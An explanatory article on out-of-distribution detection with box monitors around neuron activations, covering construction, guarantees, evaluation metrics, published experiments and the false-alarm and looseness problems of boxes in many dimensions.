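# Out-of-distribution detection with boxes around neuron activations, and what projection loses

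## Activations, unfamiliar inputs and how detection is measured

Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection recognises inputs that differ from the data a machine-learning model was trained on. A classifier trained to tell cats from dogs will label a photograph of an aeroplane "cat" or "dog", sometimes with high confidence, and an OOD detector should flag the photograph before anyone relies on the label. Box monitors, among the simplest OOD detectors, store the smallest and largest values that each neuron took on training data and raise a warning when a new input gives a neuron a value outside its range. Henzinger, Lukina and Schilling (2019) introduced the method in *Outside the Box*.

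A single layer of a network can hold hundreds or thousands of neurons, so engineers have good reasons to monitor fewer values. But any reduction discards information, which may include what set an unfamiliar input apart. Judging this trade-off requires knowing what a neuron computes, what counts as unfamiliar, and what a detection figure measures.

### From input to activation vector

A neural network classifier takes a list of numbers, such as the brightness of each pixel, and passes it through a sequence of layers made up of neurons. Each neuron multiplies every number from the previous layer by a weight, sums the products and adds a constant called the bias. The result is the neuron's pre-activation. A fixed nonlinear function turns the pre-activation into the activation, which the neuron passes on. *Gaussian-Based and Outside-the-Box Runtime Monitoring Join Forces* (Hashemi, Křetínský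 and colleagues, 2024) writes the pre-activations of a layer with weights W and bias b as z = Wᵀa + b, where a is the previous layer's activations, and the layer's output as f(z), where f is the nonlinear function.

The most common choice for f is ReLU, which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero: ReLU(z) = max(0, z). For example, if a neuron has weights 0.5 and −1 and bias 0.1, inputs of 0.8 and 0.2 give a pre-activation of 0.4 − 0.2 + 0.1 = 0.3, so the activation is also 0.3. Inputs of 0.4 and 0.6 give a pre-activation of −0.3, so the activation is 0.

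The activations of one layer form a vector with one coordinate per neuron, so a layer of 40 neurons turns each image into a point in 40-dimensional space. Box monitors use the points from one chosen layer, called the watched layer. They rely on the assumption, stated by Henzinger and colleagues, that layers near the output produce similar vectors for inputs of the same class and different vectors for inputs of different classes.

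The last layer has one neuron per class, and the prediction is the class whose neuron has the largest output. No neuron stands for "none of these", so the network assigns one of its classes to every input. Training and testing proceed as if no other classes existed, which Valdenegro-Toro (2026) calls the closed set assumption in *Uncertainty in Machine Learning*.

Adding an "anything else" class doesn't reliably detect unfamiliar inputs, because the set of things a network never learned is unlimited and a few examples don't represent the rest. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) trained a network on images of keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as examples of "else". The extra class worked for bottles and cans, which resemble cups, but failed for hamsters and mice, which are closer to the known classes.

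### Why softmax confidence is a poor warning

Classifiers usually come with a confidence figure, and a low figure might seem warning enough. The figure comes from the softmax function, which turns the final scores s₁, …, s_K into positive numbers that sum to one:

pᵢ = exp(sᵢ) / (exp(s₁) + … + exp(s_K))

Softmax turns scores of 2, 1 and 0 into 67%, 24% and 9%. It gives the same percentages for scores of −8, −9 and −10, because it depends only on the differences between scores. A confidence of 67% therefore shows that one class scored somewhat higher than the others, but not whether any class fits the input. Tripling the first set of scores to 6, 3 and 0 also triples the differences, which raises the top class to 95%.

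In *Runtime Monitoring DNN-based Perception (via the Lens of Formal Methods)*, Cheng, Luttenberger and Yan (2023) trained a classifier on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, and then fed it 10,000 pictures of clothing from Fashion-MNIST. The classifier gave about 4,000 of them a digit label with a probability between 0.95 and 1. Henzinger and colleagues saw the same pattern in a network trained on three kinds of clothing. When it was shown a fourth, unknown kind, its outputs clustered where one class takes nearly all the probability, as they did for the known kinds.

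Several causes are at work. *Noise reduction in BERT NER models for clinical entity extraction* (2026), drawing on earlier work by Pearce and colleagues, lists four:

- far from the training data, the scores can extrapolate to high confidence;
- ambiguous but perfectly ordinary inputs get low confidence, which muddies the signal from the other side;
- softmax can saturate at exactly 1.0 for familiar and unfamiliar inputs alike, so that nothing is left to rank;
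- different inputs can produce nearly the same activations in the last layers.

Pearce and colleagues considered this overlap of activations more damaging than overconfident extrapolation. It also affects box monitors. If familiar and unfamiliar inputs already have overlapping activations in the monitored layer, the monitor cannot distinguish them. Li and colleagues trained a network on aeroplanes, cats and trucks and then showed it dogs. Training had not required any feature that separates dogs from cats, and a distance measure on the network's activations distinguished dogs from familiar images barely better than chance.

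Even so, Li and colleagues note that the largest softmax probability remains competitive with much more elaborate scores, although the overall standard is low. They tested 14 networks and several scores computed from the final layer, using ImageNet-1K, a collection of photographs in a thousand classes, as the familiar data. At thresholds that accepted 95% of familiar images, the networks accepted on average more than 60% of the unfamiliar ones.

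### Detectors added after training

Some methods change how a network is trained to make it more sensitive to unfamiliar inputs. Post-hoc detectors, which include box monitors, leave the trained network and its predictions unchanged and only add a check on whether to accept each prediction. *Bounding Box Anomaly Scoring for simple and efficient Out-of-Distribution detection* (Yahiaoui, Daniel and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual form, in which a function S assigns each input x a score, higher for less familiar inputs, and the detector warns when S(x) exceeds a threshold. The score may use the final outputs, as softmax confidence does, or the activations of an inner layer.

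### What counts as unfamiliar

In-distribution inputs are inputs of the kind the network learned from, and OOD inputs are all others. *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need* (Guérin, Delmas and colleagues, 2022) sorts the OOD test sets in the literature into three groups. A novelty belongs to a class the network never learned, like a frog shown to a cat-and-dog classifier. Under covariate shift, the class is known but the conditions have changed, through fog, blur or a failing camera. An adversarial input contains small changes made deliberately to cause an error.

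The boundary between in-distribution and OOD inputs is clearest for novelties and close to arbitrary for covariate shift. Guérin and colleagues show this by brightening the test images of CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. Their network classified 93.7% of the original images correctly, 80.4% at brightness factor 2, 55.2% at factor 3 and 37.9% at factor 4, but these accuracies don't show where the images leave the distribution. Researchers also draw the line in different places. Valdenegro-Toro counts a dog of a breed missing from the training data as OOD if it looks different enough from the training dogs. *OpenOOD v1.5*, a standard benchmark by Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2023), counts a blurry dog as in-distribution because "dog" is still the right answer.

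OOD inputs are also divided by difficulty into near-OOD inputs, which closely resemble the training data, and far-OOD inputs, which plainly differ from it. For a CIFAR-10 classifier, Zhang and colleagues use other photographs of objects as near-OOD, and handwritten digits, house numbers, textures and scenery as far-OOD. ImageNet's thousand classes are so varied that they found no clean way to divide the test sets by content, so they sorted them by how well existing detectors did on them. Lower near-OOD results on that benchmark are therefore partly a consequence of how the test sets were sorted.

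### Unfamiliar inputs and wrong predictions

Users mostly want to know whether a prediction is wrong, but OOD detection tests whether the input is unfamiliar. Guérin and colleagues call the detection of wrong predictions "out-of-model-scope" detection and describe two cases where the two tasks differ. A network may classify a brightened truck correctly, in which case an OOD detector that rejects the image discards a correct answer. A network may also misclassify an ordinary in-distribution image, and an OOD detector that correctly accepts the image lets the error through. When the OOD inputs are novelties, the first case can't arise because every available label is wrong, but the second still can.

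They conclude that monitors for safety-critical systems should be tested on how well they detect wrong predictions. The argument is strong where labelled data exist, because errors are then easy to count and nobody has to decide where the distribution ends. It also has some experimental support. In *From Misclassifications to Outliers*, Li, Sha and colleagues (2026) trained two versions of one network on the hundred-class image collection CIFAR-100, the second with a technique called CutMix. The CutMix version was better at separating CIFAR-100 images from handwritten digits but worse at giving low confidence to its own mistakes. Li, Sha and colleagues recommend using an OOD score to detect unfamiliar inputs and another score to detect wrong predictions, each with its own threshold, though they found that the OOD score added little when the unfamiliar inputs were near-OOD.

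Papers on box monitors mix two tasks, detecting novelties and detecting wrong predictions, so their figures should be read with care. Henzinger and colleagues set out to detect novelties, but their plots count any wrong prediction outside the box as a success, including mistakes on known classes. Hashemi and colleagues measure wrong predictions throughout. They drop OOD images that the network classified correctly and add in-distribution images that it got wrong.

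### Boxes as abstractions

The idea behind the box comes from program analysis, which works out what a program can do without running it on every possible input. Suppose a variable can take only the values 3, 7 and 20. An analyst can replace these with the interval from 3 to 20, which is easier to store and calculate with. The interval also contains values the variable never takes, such as 5. The analyst accepts this imprecision because the interval includes every value the variable can take.

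An abstraction here is a simple set that contains a more complicated one. For a monitor, the complicated set X consists of the activation vectors recorded on training data, and the abstraction Y contains all of X. If the monitor watches d neurons, a box is the product of d intervals, [l₁, u₁] × … × [l_d, u_d], where lᵢ and uᵢ are the smallest and largest recorded values of neuron i. Storing the box takes 2d numbers, and checking a new vector takes at most 2d comparisons, however large the training set was.

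Henzinger and colleagues illustrate this with a layer of two neurons and nine training inputs. The four inputs of class A produce the vectors (0.30, 0.45), (0.38, 0.51), (0.40, 0.48) and (0.52, 0.48), so the box for A is [0.30, 0.52] × [0.45, 0.51]. The five inputs of class B give the box [0, 0.04] × [0.27, 0.39]. Suppose a new input produces the vector (0.45, 0.30) and the network predicts A. The first neuron is within its range for A, but the second is well below its minimum of 0.45, so the monitor warns.

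A vector of (0.31, 0.50) would pass, although no training input of class A produced a vector in that upper left corner of the box. The box records only the range of each neuron, not which values occurred together. Cheng and colleagues illustrate the same problem for any check that treats neurons one at a time. If the recorded vectors lie along a slanted ellipse, a point well off the ellipse can still have both coordinates within their usual ranges.

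A vector outside the box therefore certainly differs from every vector recorded for that class, but one inside it may not resemble any of them either. Being outside the box is still weaker evidence than it would be in program analysis, where the abstraction covers everything a program can do. A monitor's box is built only from the activations that the training data produced, so an ordinary new input can fall outside it.

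### Measuring a detector

A false alarm is a warning on an input the detector should have accepted, and a miss is when it gives no warning on an input it should have rejected. The true positive rate is the share of inputs needing rejection that trigger a warning, so it equals one minus the miss rate.

Suppose a detector gives four in-distribution inputs the scores 0, 1, 2 and 6, and four OOD inputs the scores 3, 5, 7 and 9. Its rates depend on the threshold.

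| Warn when the score is above | True positive rate | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|
| −1 | 100% | 100% |
| 2 | 100% | 25% |
| 4 | 75% | 25% |
| 6 | 50% | 0% |

The detector in the first row warns about every input, so it has a perfect true positive rate but is useless. A true positive rate is only meaningful alongside the false-alarm rate. A detector that warned at random on 10% of all inputs would catch about 10% of the bad ones, so a true positive rate of 20% is a modest improvement on chance when the false-alarm rate is 10%, but no improvement when it is 20%. Hashemi and colleagues therefore set the threshold so that 90% of correctly classified in-distribution inputs raise no alarm, then compare true positive rates.

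AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, can be computed without choosing a threshold. It equals the probability that a random OOD input scores higher than a random in-distribution input. The example has 4 × 4 = 16 such pairs, and the OOD input scores higher in 14 of them, so the AUROC is 14/16, or 87.5%. In the other two pairs, OOD inputs scoring 3 and 5 fall below an in-distribution input scoring 6. A useless detector has an AUROC of 50%, and a perfect one has 100%.

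FPR95, the false positive rate at a 95% true positive rate, fixes a threshold, but researchers disagree about which group to call positive. Zhang and colleagues call the OOD inputs positive. Their threshold must catch 95% of OOD inputs, which with only four means all of them, and the false positive rate is then 25%. *Recent Advances in Out-of-Distribution Detection with CLIP-Like Models* (2025), a survey, calls the in-distribution inputs positive. Its threshold must accept 95% of them, again all four here, and the false positive rate is the share of OOD inputs that are also accepted, which is 50% for the same eight scores. Humblot-Renaux, Escalera and Moeslund (2023) noticed this mismatch in *Beyond AUROC & co. for evaluating out-of-distribution detection performance* and also found papers that never state which convention they use.

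A detector can have a good AUROC and still perform badly at a particular threshold. Humblot-Renaux and colleagues tested ODIN, a detector that refines softmax confidence, on a CIFAR-10 network. It reached an AUROC of 89.9% against photographs of house numbers, but it missed 50.9% of them when the threshold was set to allow 5% false alarms. At the same threshold, it missed only 4.3% of images from the Tiny ImageNet dataset. Someone deploying a detector has to choose one threshold without knowing which kind of unfamiliar input will arrive, so the researchers advise against tuning the threshold on the OOD data used for the final test.

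The original box monitor either accepts an input or warns, so each test gives one true positive rate and one false-alarm rate. To vary a threshold and compute an AUROC, the monitor needs a graded score, such as the number of neurons whose activations fall outside their intervals or how far outside they fall.

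## The 2020 box monitor: construction, guarantees and results

Henzinger and colleagues released their monitor as a preprint in late 2019 and presented it at the European Conference on Artificial Intelligence in 2020. Cheng and colleagues note that the same idea appeared independently in a 2020 paper on proving networks safe. The monitor in that paper stores one box for the whole training set and widens every interval by a small constant at both ends. Henzinger and colleagues keep separate boxes for each class, usually several per class, and compare a new input only with the boxes of the class the network predicts.

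### Building the boxes

The construction needs a trained network, a set of labelled inputs (normally the network's own training data), a watched layer and a clustering parameter τ. For each class it takes three steps:

1. Run the network on every input with that label, keep the inputs that the network classifies correctly, and record their activation vectors in the watched layer.
2. Divide the recorded vectors into clusters.
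3. Find the smallest and largest value of each coordinate within each cluster, and store these intervals as a box.

Leaving out misclassified inputs is optional, but Henzinger and colleagues found that it seemed to reduce misses. This is probably because a cat that the network mistakes for a dog tends to have a dog-like activation vector, and including that vector in the cat box would stretch the box towards the dogs' vectors.

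Clustering is optional too, though it can make the monitor much more precise. The vectors of one class often lie in separate regions, and a single box around all of them would also cover the empty space in between. The clustering algorithm is k-means, which places k centres among the vectors, assigns each vector to its nearest centre, moves each centre to the mean of its vectors, and repeats until nothing changes. The user has to fix k in advance, so the monitor's construction starts with one cluster and adds more for as long as they help. Wu, Falcone and Bensalem (2021), in *Customizable Reference Runtime Monitoring of Neural Networks using Resolution Boxes*, write out the stopping rule. Let I_k be the sum of the squared distances from each vector to its cluster's centre when there are k clusters. The algorithm stops at k clusters when

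1 − I_{k+1} / I_k < τ.

With τ = 0.07, the method adds another cluster only if this reduces the sum by at least 7%. A small τ therefore produces many tight boxes, and a τ near 1 produces a few loose ones, often just one per class.

### Checking a new input

At run time the network predicts a class, and the monitor reads the activation vector from the watched layer during the same pass. The monitor accepts the prediction if at least one of the predicted class's boxes contains the vector, and warns otherwise. It ignores the boxes of other classes, so a novel input whose vector lands in a "cat" box still triggers a warning if the network classifies it as a dog and the vector is outside every "dog" box.

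Fitting boxes to m vectors with d coordinates takes O(dm) time, because the algorithm compares each recorded number only with the current minimum and maximum. Checking one box takes O(d) time, and both the checking time and the memory grow with the number of boxes. The algorithm can extend a box to include a new training input without revisiting earlier inputs. These figures exclude k-means, which in practice takes most of the construction time.

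### A worked example

The nine activation vectors in the previous section came from a small network with two inputs, x₁ and x₂, and two neurons in the watched layer. The slides by Henzinger and colleagues give its weights. All biases are zero, and the two activations are

h₁ = max(0, −0.2x₁ + 0.8x₂)

h₂ = max(0, 0.3x₁ + 0.6x₂).

The network then computes a score for each class, 1.1h₁ + 0.2h₂ for A and 0.1h₁ + 0.8h₂ for B, and predicts the class with the higher score.

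The training input (0.5, 0.6) belongs to class A. Its activations are −0.10 + 0.48 = 0.38 and 0.15 + 0.36 = 0.51, and its scores are 0.520 for A and 0.446 for B. The network therefore classifies it correctly, so the monitor records the vector (0.38, 0.51). The training input (0.9, 0.2) belongs to class B. ReLU changes its first pre-activation from −0.02 to 0, and its vector is (0, 0.39). With one cluster per class, the nine training inputs give the boxes already shown, [0.30, 0.52] × [0.45, 0.51] for A and [0, 0.04] × [0.27, 0.39] for B.

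The slides then test two new inputs.

| New input | Activation vector | Prediction | Monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.3, 0.7) | (0.50, 0.51) | A | accepts |
| (0.2, 0.3) | (0.20, 0.24) | A | warns |

The vector (0.50, 0.51) lies on the upper edge of the box for A, so it counts as inside. The vector (0.20, 0.24) is below the minimum in both coordinates.

Any softmax confidence threshold high enough to exclude the rejected input would also exclude a training input. The rejected input's scores of 0.268 and 0.212 give class A a probability of 51.4%, while the training input (0.5, 0.5), with scores of 0.42 and 0.39, gets only 50.7%.

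The example uses one cluster per class for simplicity, but the stopping rule would produce more. Splitting class A's four vectors into two clusters reduces the sum of squared distances by 72%, from 0.0266 to 0.0074, far more than τ = 0.07 requires. One cluster then has the box [0.30, 0.40] × [0.45, 0.51], and the other is the single point (0.52, 0.48). The monitor now warns about (0.50, 0.51), which it accepted before. With so few vectors, splitting would continue until every vector had its own box, and the monitor would reject practically every new input. This doesn't happen with a real training set, which has thousands of vectors per class, but a smaller τ still leads to more warnings, both correct and false.

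### Two guarantees and their limits

Henzinger and colleagues state two propositions about the monitor. Proposition 1 is that the monitor always accepts an input used to build it. This holds because the input's vector belongs to some cluster, the cluster's box contains all its vectors, and the network computes the same vector and class at run time. The guarantee doesn't cover training inputs that the network misclassified, because they contributed to no box. It also assumes exact arithmetic. Wu and colleagues warn that building and querying boxes both require precise computation, and a small rounding difference could push a vector on the edge of its box outside it.

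Proposition 2 assumes that the abstraction has converged, meaning that no further input of a known class would enlarge it. The monitor then accepts every correct prediction, so whenever it warns, the input doesn't belong to the predicted class. This follows almost directly from the definition of convergence, because if no input of a class can enlarge the boxes, all inputs of that class already lie inside them.

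The guarantee fails easily without convergence. Suppose the small network receives the input (0.2, 0.72), also from class A. This input differs from the training input (0.2, 0.70) by only 0.02 in the second coordinate, and the network classifies it correctly. Its activation vector is (0.536, 0.492), but the box for A ends at 0.52 in the first coordinate, so the monitor raises a false alarm.

Testing cannot confirm convergence, because that would require every possible input of the known classes. If a thousand new images all stay inside the boxes, that is encouraging evidence but not proof. Suppose one neuron has n recorded values, and a new input is drawn from the same source. Each of the n + 1 values is equally likely to be the largest, so the new one exceeds the old maximum with probability 1/(n + 1), or less if ties are possible. The same goes for the minimum. With 6,000 training images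 in a class and a single box, the chance of falling outside the interval is up to 2 in 6,001, or about 0.03% per neuron. This chance is small, but it never reaches zero for a neuron whose values vary continuously, and every additional neuron adds another chance of a false alarm.

Neither proposition limits how many novelties the monitor misses. A monitor with infinitely large boxes has converged and satisfies both, yet it accepts every novelty. How many novelties a real monitor catches depends on how well the watched layer separates familiar from unfamiliar inputs, which only experiments can test.

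Henzinger and colleagues use the propositions to interpret errors. If a false alarm comes from a vector just outside a box, the box is too tight and can be enlarged. If the vector is far outside, the network has processed the input in a way that never occurred during training, and the training data were probably insufficient. A miss suggests that a box is too loose, and their remedy is finer clustering.

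### The experiments

Henzinger and colleagues created novelties by withholding classes from training. They trained a network on the first k of a dataset's n classes, built the monitor from the same training images, and ran both on the whole test set, including the withheld classes. They repeated this for different values of k, starting at 2. The order of the classes made no significant difference in further experiments. The four datasets were MNIST, Fashion-MNIST, CIFAR-10 and the German Traffic Sign Recognition Benchmark (GTSRB). Their slides list the monitored layers for each dataset.

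| Dataset | Classes | Accuracy on test images of known classes | Watched layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 10 | 99% | last four (283 neurons) |
| Fashion-MNIST | 10 | 91–99% | last five (602 neurons) |
| CIFAR-10 | 10 | 71–95% | last four (826 neurons) |
| GTSRB | 43 | 88–97% | last hidden layer (84 neurons) |

The networks were small, with 8,280 hidden neurons for MNIST and Fashion-MNIST and 77,884 for CIFAR-10 and GTSRB. The monitor read about 7% of these neurons on Fashion-MNIST and at most a few per cent on the other three datasets. The slides list larger networks and datasets as future work and describe expected difficulties in scaling up, with clustering as the bottleneck.

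Henzinger and colleagues set τ to 0.07 for the first three datasets. GTSRB has fewer than 1,000 training images per class, too few for the boxes to come near convergence, so they used a coarser τ of 0.3 and widened the boxes by 10%. They report GTSRB results only with at most 20 of the 43 classes known, so more than half of the classes were always unfamiliar.

The paper's bar charts show detected errors, missed errors and false alarms as shares of all test images. This makes the bars hard to compare across values of k, the number of known classes. With two of the ten digits known, about 80% of the MNIST test images are novelties, and with nine known only about 10% are. A tall bar of detected errors at small k therefore reflects the number of novelties as well as the quality of the monitor.

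The "detected errors" also include the network's mistakes on known classes. This hardly matters on MNIST, where a network with 99% accuracy makes about 90 mistakes on 9,000 images of known digits, compared with 1,000 images of the withheld digit. It could matter a great deal on CIFAR-10. If the lowest accuracy in the table, 71%, belongs to a network with nine known classes, that network makes about 2,600 mistakes on known classes, compared with 1,000 images of the withheld class. Most of the errors the monitor should catch would then be mistakes on known classes, and a chart of "novelty detection" would largely measure how well the monitor detects those mistakes.

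To simulate convergence, Henzinger and colleagues added the test images of the known classes to the training data for one version of the monitor, then tested it on the same images. False alarms disappeared, but Proposition 1 guarantees this for images in the training data, so the result is not evidence about new images. It is more informative that the larger boxes often caught almost as many errors as before. On these datasets, the boxes could therefore grow to cover thousands more familiar images without taking in many unfamiliar ones.

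All the novelties were ordinary images from withheld classes, so detecting them does not imply that the monitor would also detect inputs deliberately altered to evade it.

### Comparison with softmax thresholds and Boolean patterns

Henzinger and colleagues compared the boxes with a simple confidence check, which warns when the largest softmax probability is below a threshold α, set to 0.9 or 0.99. Since the largest of k probabilities is always at least 1/k, they rescaled the threshold to 1/k + α(1 − 1/k), which turns 0.9 into 0.95 for two classes. Even with this stricter threshold, the confidence check did poorly when the network had been trained on only a few classes.

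A softmax threshold is a kind of box on the output layer alone. It restricts the predicted class's probability to [α, 1] and leaves every other coordinate unrestricted. A user chooses α by hand, whereas the box monitor's limits come from data. Henzinger and colleagues also tried combining the two checks, for example by applying the softmax threshold to inputs the boxes had accepted, but found no combination that was clearly better.

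The other competing method, the earlier Boolean monitor, records only whether each neuron is active (above zero) and warns when the pattern of active and inactive neurons is new. Because it ignores the size of the activations, it can miss a novel input. In the worked example, both neurons are active for every training input of class A and for the vector (0.20, 0.24), so a Boolean monitor would accept that vector, which the box monitor rejects.

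Memory use was the Boolean monitor's bigger problem in this comparison. The monitor stores the known patterns as a logical formula, and building this formula for a layer of 84 neurons exhausted 8 GB of memory, so Henzinger and colleagues could test it only on the 40-neuron last hidden layer of the network for MNIST and Fashion-MNIST.

The box monitor ran quickly on a laptop with a four-core processor. The times below are averages over the different numbers of known classes, and the last column shows the average checking time per test image.

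| Dataset | Clustering | Fitting boxes | Checking the test set | Per test image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 158.8 s | 7.6 s | 2.1 s | 0.21 ms |
| Fashion-MNIST | 198.1 s | 14.3 s | 4.4 s | 0.44 ms |
| CIFAR-10 | 168.1 s | 15.2 s | 5.6 s | 0.56 ms |
| GTSRB | 6.1 s | 1.3 s | 9.2 s | 0.73 ms |

On MNIST, Henzinger and colleagues report training times of 8 seconds for the box monitor and 48 seconds for the Boolean monitor. The 8 seconds seem to cover only fitting the boxes. Clustering brings the total to about 166 seconds, more than three times the Boolean monitor's, though the box monitor covered four layers and the Boolean monitor only one. At run time, the box monitor took 2 seconds for the 10,000 test images and the Boolean monitor took 17. For a monitor that has to keep up with a network, this difference probably matters more than a few minutes of preparation.

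### Watching several layers

Henzinger and colleagues present their 2020 algorithms for a single layer, but in most of their experiments they monitored four or five. They built a separate monitor for each layer and accepted a prediction only if every monitor accepted it. Yahiaoui and colleagues describe the 2020 monitor as single-layer.

An alternative is to join the activation vectors of all the layers into one long vector and fit boxes to that. With a single box per class, the two designs give identical results, since a neuron's minimum and maximum don't depend on which other neurons share its vector. They differ when a class has several clusters. Suppose it has two, and its training inputs always fall either in the first box of both layers or in the second box of both. An input that falls in the first box of one layer and the second box of the other would pass two separate monitors, but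 a joint monitor could reject it. Henzinger and colleagues still monitor each layer separately because they consider such links between layers less important, and because clustering works worse on longer vectors.

The monitor warns if any layer rejects the input, so monitoring another layer can only add warnings. Henzinger and colleagues tried every combination of the last three hidden layers on MNIST and found that most of the additional warnings were correct. The last hidden layer alone was precise enough for networks trained on many digits, but for networks trained on few, combining layers detected more than any single layer could. This may be because a network trained to tell only two digits apart has little need to keep other features in its last layers, though the experiment doesn't test that.

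In *Gaussian-based runtime detection of out-of-distribution inputs for neural networks*, Hashemi, Křetínský and colleagues report results for a different monitor on the same MNIST architecture. Their monitor gives each neuron an interval of two standard deviations around its mean and warns when too few neurons are within their intervals. It detected 44.6% of the novelties when watching the fifth of the network's eight layers and 73.5% when watching the eighth. Watching the last four layers together raised detection to 80.0%, but the share of warnings that were false rose from 6.4% for the eighth layer alone to 9.8%. These results support the choice of late layers and suggest that most of the benefit comes from one or two of them.

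The best layer to monitor varies with the data. Wu and colleagues tested box monitors on single layers and got the best results from the output layer on MNIST. On Fashion-MNIST, the fourth layer from the end did better than the last three in most cases. They found no general rule for predicting which layer would work best.

### Enlarging the boxes

A user who wants fewer false alarms can enlarge the boxes. If an interval has centre c and half-width r, enlarging it by a factor γ gives

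[c − (1 + γ)r, c + (1 + γ)r],

so γ = 0.1 makes each interval 10% wider. For any vector outside a box, it is easy to calculate the γ that would just bring it inside. For each coordinate, divide the vector's distance from the centre by the half-width, then take the largest of these ratios and subtract 1.

In the worked example, the box for A has its centre at (0.41, 0.48) and half-widths of 0.11 and 0.03. The false alarm at (0.536, 0.492) has ratios of 1.15 and 0.4, so enlarging the box by γ = 0.15 is enough to include it. The unfamiliar vector (0.20, 0.24) has ratios of 1.9 and 8, so the box would include it only if γ were at least 7. A modest enlargement therefore removes the false alarm, and the monitor still detects the unfamiliar vector.

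Real data rarely leave so wide a gap. Henzinger and colleagues calculated γ for the MNIST test images when the network knew five digits and the other five were unfamiliar. The smallest enlargement that removed every false alarm was γ = 0.09, so it kept the most detections of any enlargement that did so. They chose this value using the test results, and another batch of digits might contain a vector slightly further out. The value mainly suggests that most false alarms on MNIST were close to the edge of a box, which fits their diagnosis that such boxes are slightly too tight.

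Relative enlargement cannot widen an interval of zero length. For example, if a neuron was at zero for every training input in a cluster, its interval is [0, 0], and multiplying its width by any factor leaves it unchanged. Wu and colleagues report that boxes fitted to clusters often have such intervals. Only a fixed margin, like the constant in the version that Cheng and colleagues describe, widens them.

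Enlargement also doesn't help with the opposite problem, where one unusual training input stretches an interval far beyond the usual values. Hinkamp, Klüttermann and Müller (2026), in *RangeAD*, cut off a small fraction of the recorded values at each end, typically 1% or 0.1%, and count the neurons whose values fall outside the remaining range. Proposition 1 then no longer holds, because some training inputs lie outside the intervals.

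### Later tests of the same monitor

Hashemi and colleagues reran the monitor with the same four datasets, network designs and monitor settings, and got less favourable results than the original charts suggest. Their own monitor doesn't account for which values occur together or divide classes into clusters. Surprisingly, when they adjusted it to a similar false-alarm rate, it was mostly as good as the boxes or better, and clearly better on CIFAR-10. Both monitors occasionally had low detection rates and high false-alarm rates, which the researchers consider a problem for industrial use.

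The inventors of the box monitor tested it again in *Into the Unknown* (Lukina, Schilling and Henzinger, 2020), in a system that asks a person to label suspicious images and retrains the network on new classes as they appear. The share of the boxes' warnings that were correct ranged from 54% on Fashion-MNIST to 71% on EMNIST, a dataset of handwritten letters and digits. For random warnings, it was between 29% and 50% on the four datasets with a reported figure. A softmax threshold of 0.9 did better than the boxes on MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and GTSRB, and worse on CIFAR-10 and EMNIST. These figures don't directly contradict the earlier 2020 comparison, because the network kept changing during the tests and the monitor read transformed activations instead of the neurons themselves. But they make it hard to argue that boxes are generally better than softmax confidence.

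Wu and colleagues looked for the cause of the misses. They noted that the 2020 experiments had not examined how τ affects performance, and they tried twelve values between 0.01 and 1, using the same MNIST network design but training it on all ten digits. They tested the monitors on 10,000 digits and 10,000 pictures of clothing. With monitors on the output layer, false alarms were rare but misses were very common. For most classes, lowering τ reduced the misses, and the number of correctly accepted digits usually began to fall only when τ was below about 0.1. The boxes had therefore been too loose over most of the range. For the digits 3, 5, 6 and 9, however, changing τ made no difference. The best setting varied by class, and Wu and colleagues recommend choosing τ separately for each class and layer, whereas the 2020 monitor used one value throughout.

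## Why boxes fit poorly in high dimensions, and tighter alternatives

A box around the activations of many neurons can be too loose, because it accepts combinations of values that never occurred together in training, and also too tight, because each extra neuron adds another way for an ordinary input to fall outside. A smaller shape accepts fewer of those unseen combinations but rejects more ordinary inputs.

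### Empty corners

A box around two neurons has four corners, because each neuron's value can be low or high. Each additional neuron doubles the number of corners, so a box around d neurons has 2^d. That is about 1.1 trillion for the 40-neuron hidden layer in the 2020 MNIST experiments, and about 2 × 10²⁵ for the 84-neuron layer of the traffic-sign network. The 40-neuron box accepts vectors in every corner, but MNIST's 60,000 training images would occupy fewer than one corner in 18 million even if each image's vector lay in a different one.

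The box is too loose when neurons are correlated, because familiar inputs then never produce many of the combinations it accepts. Empty corners alone don't show that the box is too loose. If the neurons varied independently, any mix of low and high values would be legitimate, and most corners would be empty only because the training set is finite.

If the activations of two neurons with correlation ρ fill an ellipse, the ellipse covers (π/4)√(1 − ρ²) of the smallest axis-aligned box around it. That is 79% at ρ = 0 and 34% at ρ = 0.9. With 20 pairs at ρ = 0.9, each independent of the others, familiar vectors fill about one part in two billion of the 40-dimensional box.

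This figure measures volume, not how often the monitor misses unfamiliar inputs. The monitor misses such an input only if the network maps it inside the box, and these inputs don't spread evenly through the box.

### How false alarms accumulate

Suppose a box encloses m training vectors, and a new input comes from the same continuous distribution. By the ranking argument in the previous section, a single neuron's new value falls outside its old range with probability 2/(m + 1), so it stays inside with probability (m − 1)/(m + 1). If the d neurons are independent, the probability that all of them stay inside is the product of d such factors, so the false-alarm probability is

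1 − ((m − 1)/(m + 1))^d.

| Watched neurons | False alarms, m = 1,000 | False alarms, m = 6,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2% | 0.03% |
| 40 | 7.7% | 1.3% |
| 84 | 15.5% | 2.8% |
| 512 | 64.1% | 15.7% |

Neurons in one layer are rarely independent, since they all take input from the same previous layer. If we pool the new vector with the m training vectors and mark every vector that holds the largest or smallest value of at least one neuron, the new vector lies outside the box exactly when it is marked. Each of the m + 1 vectors is equally likely to be the new one, so the false-alarm probability is the expected number of marked vectors divided by m + 1. Correlation between neurons changes this probability only by changing the expected number of marked vectors.

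There are 2d extremes, so the probability of a false alarm is at most 2d/(m + 1), regardless of how the neurons depend on each other. Correlation usually lowers this probability because one vector then often holds several extremes. If all neurons rise and fall together, only two vectors hold extremes, and the layer raises no more false alarms than a single neuron.

The same limit appears in scenario optimisation, the study of solutions that must satisfy a constraint for each of m random samples. *Bridging conformal prediction and scenario optimization* (O'Sullivan, Romao and Margellos, 2025) shows that, when no samples are discarded, the expected probability that a new sample violates its constraint is at most the number of adjustable quantities divided by m + 1. A box around d neurons has 2d of these. For m = 1,000, the limit is 16.8% at 84 neurons, close to the independent case. At 512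 neurons it exceeds 100%, so it rules nothing out.

The count also gives an estimate of the false alarm rate from training data alone. Any training vector that holds an extreme would fall outside a box around all the others, so the estimate is the share of training vectors that hold one. In the worked example, that share is three of class A's four vectors, so it isn't surprising that the box soon raised a false alarm.

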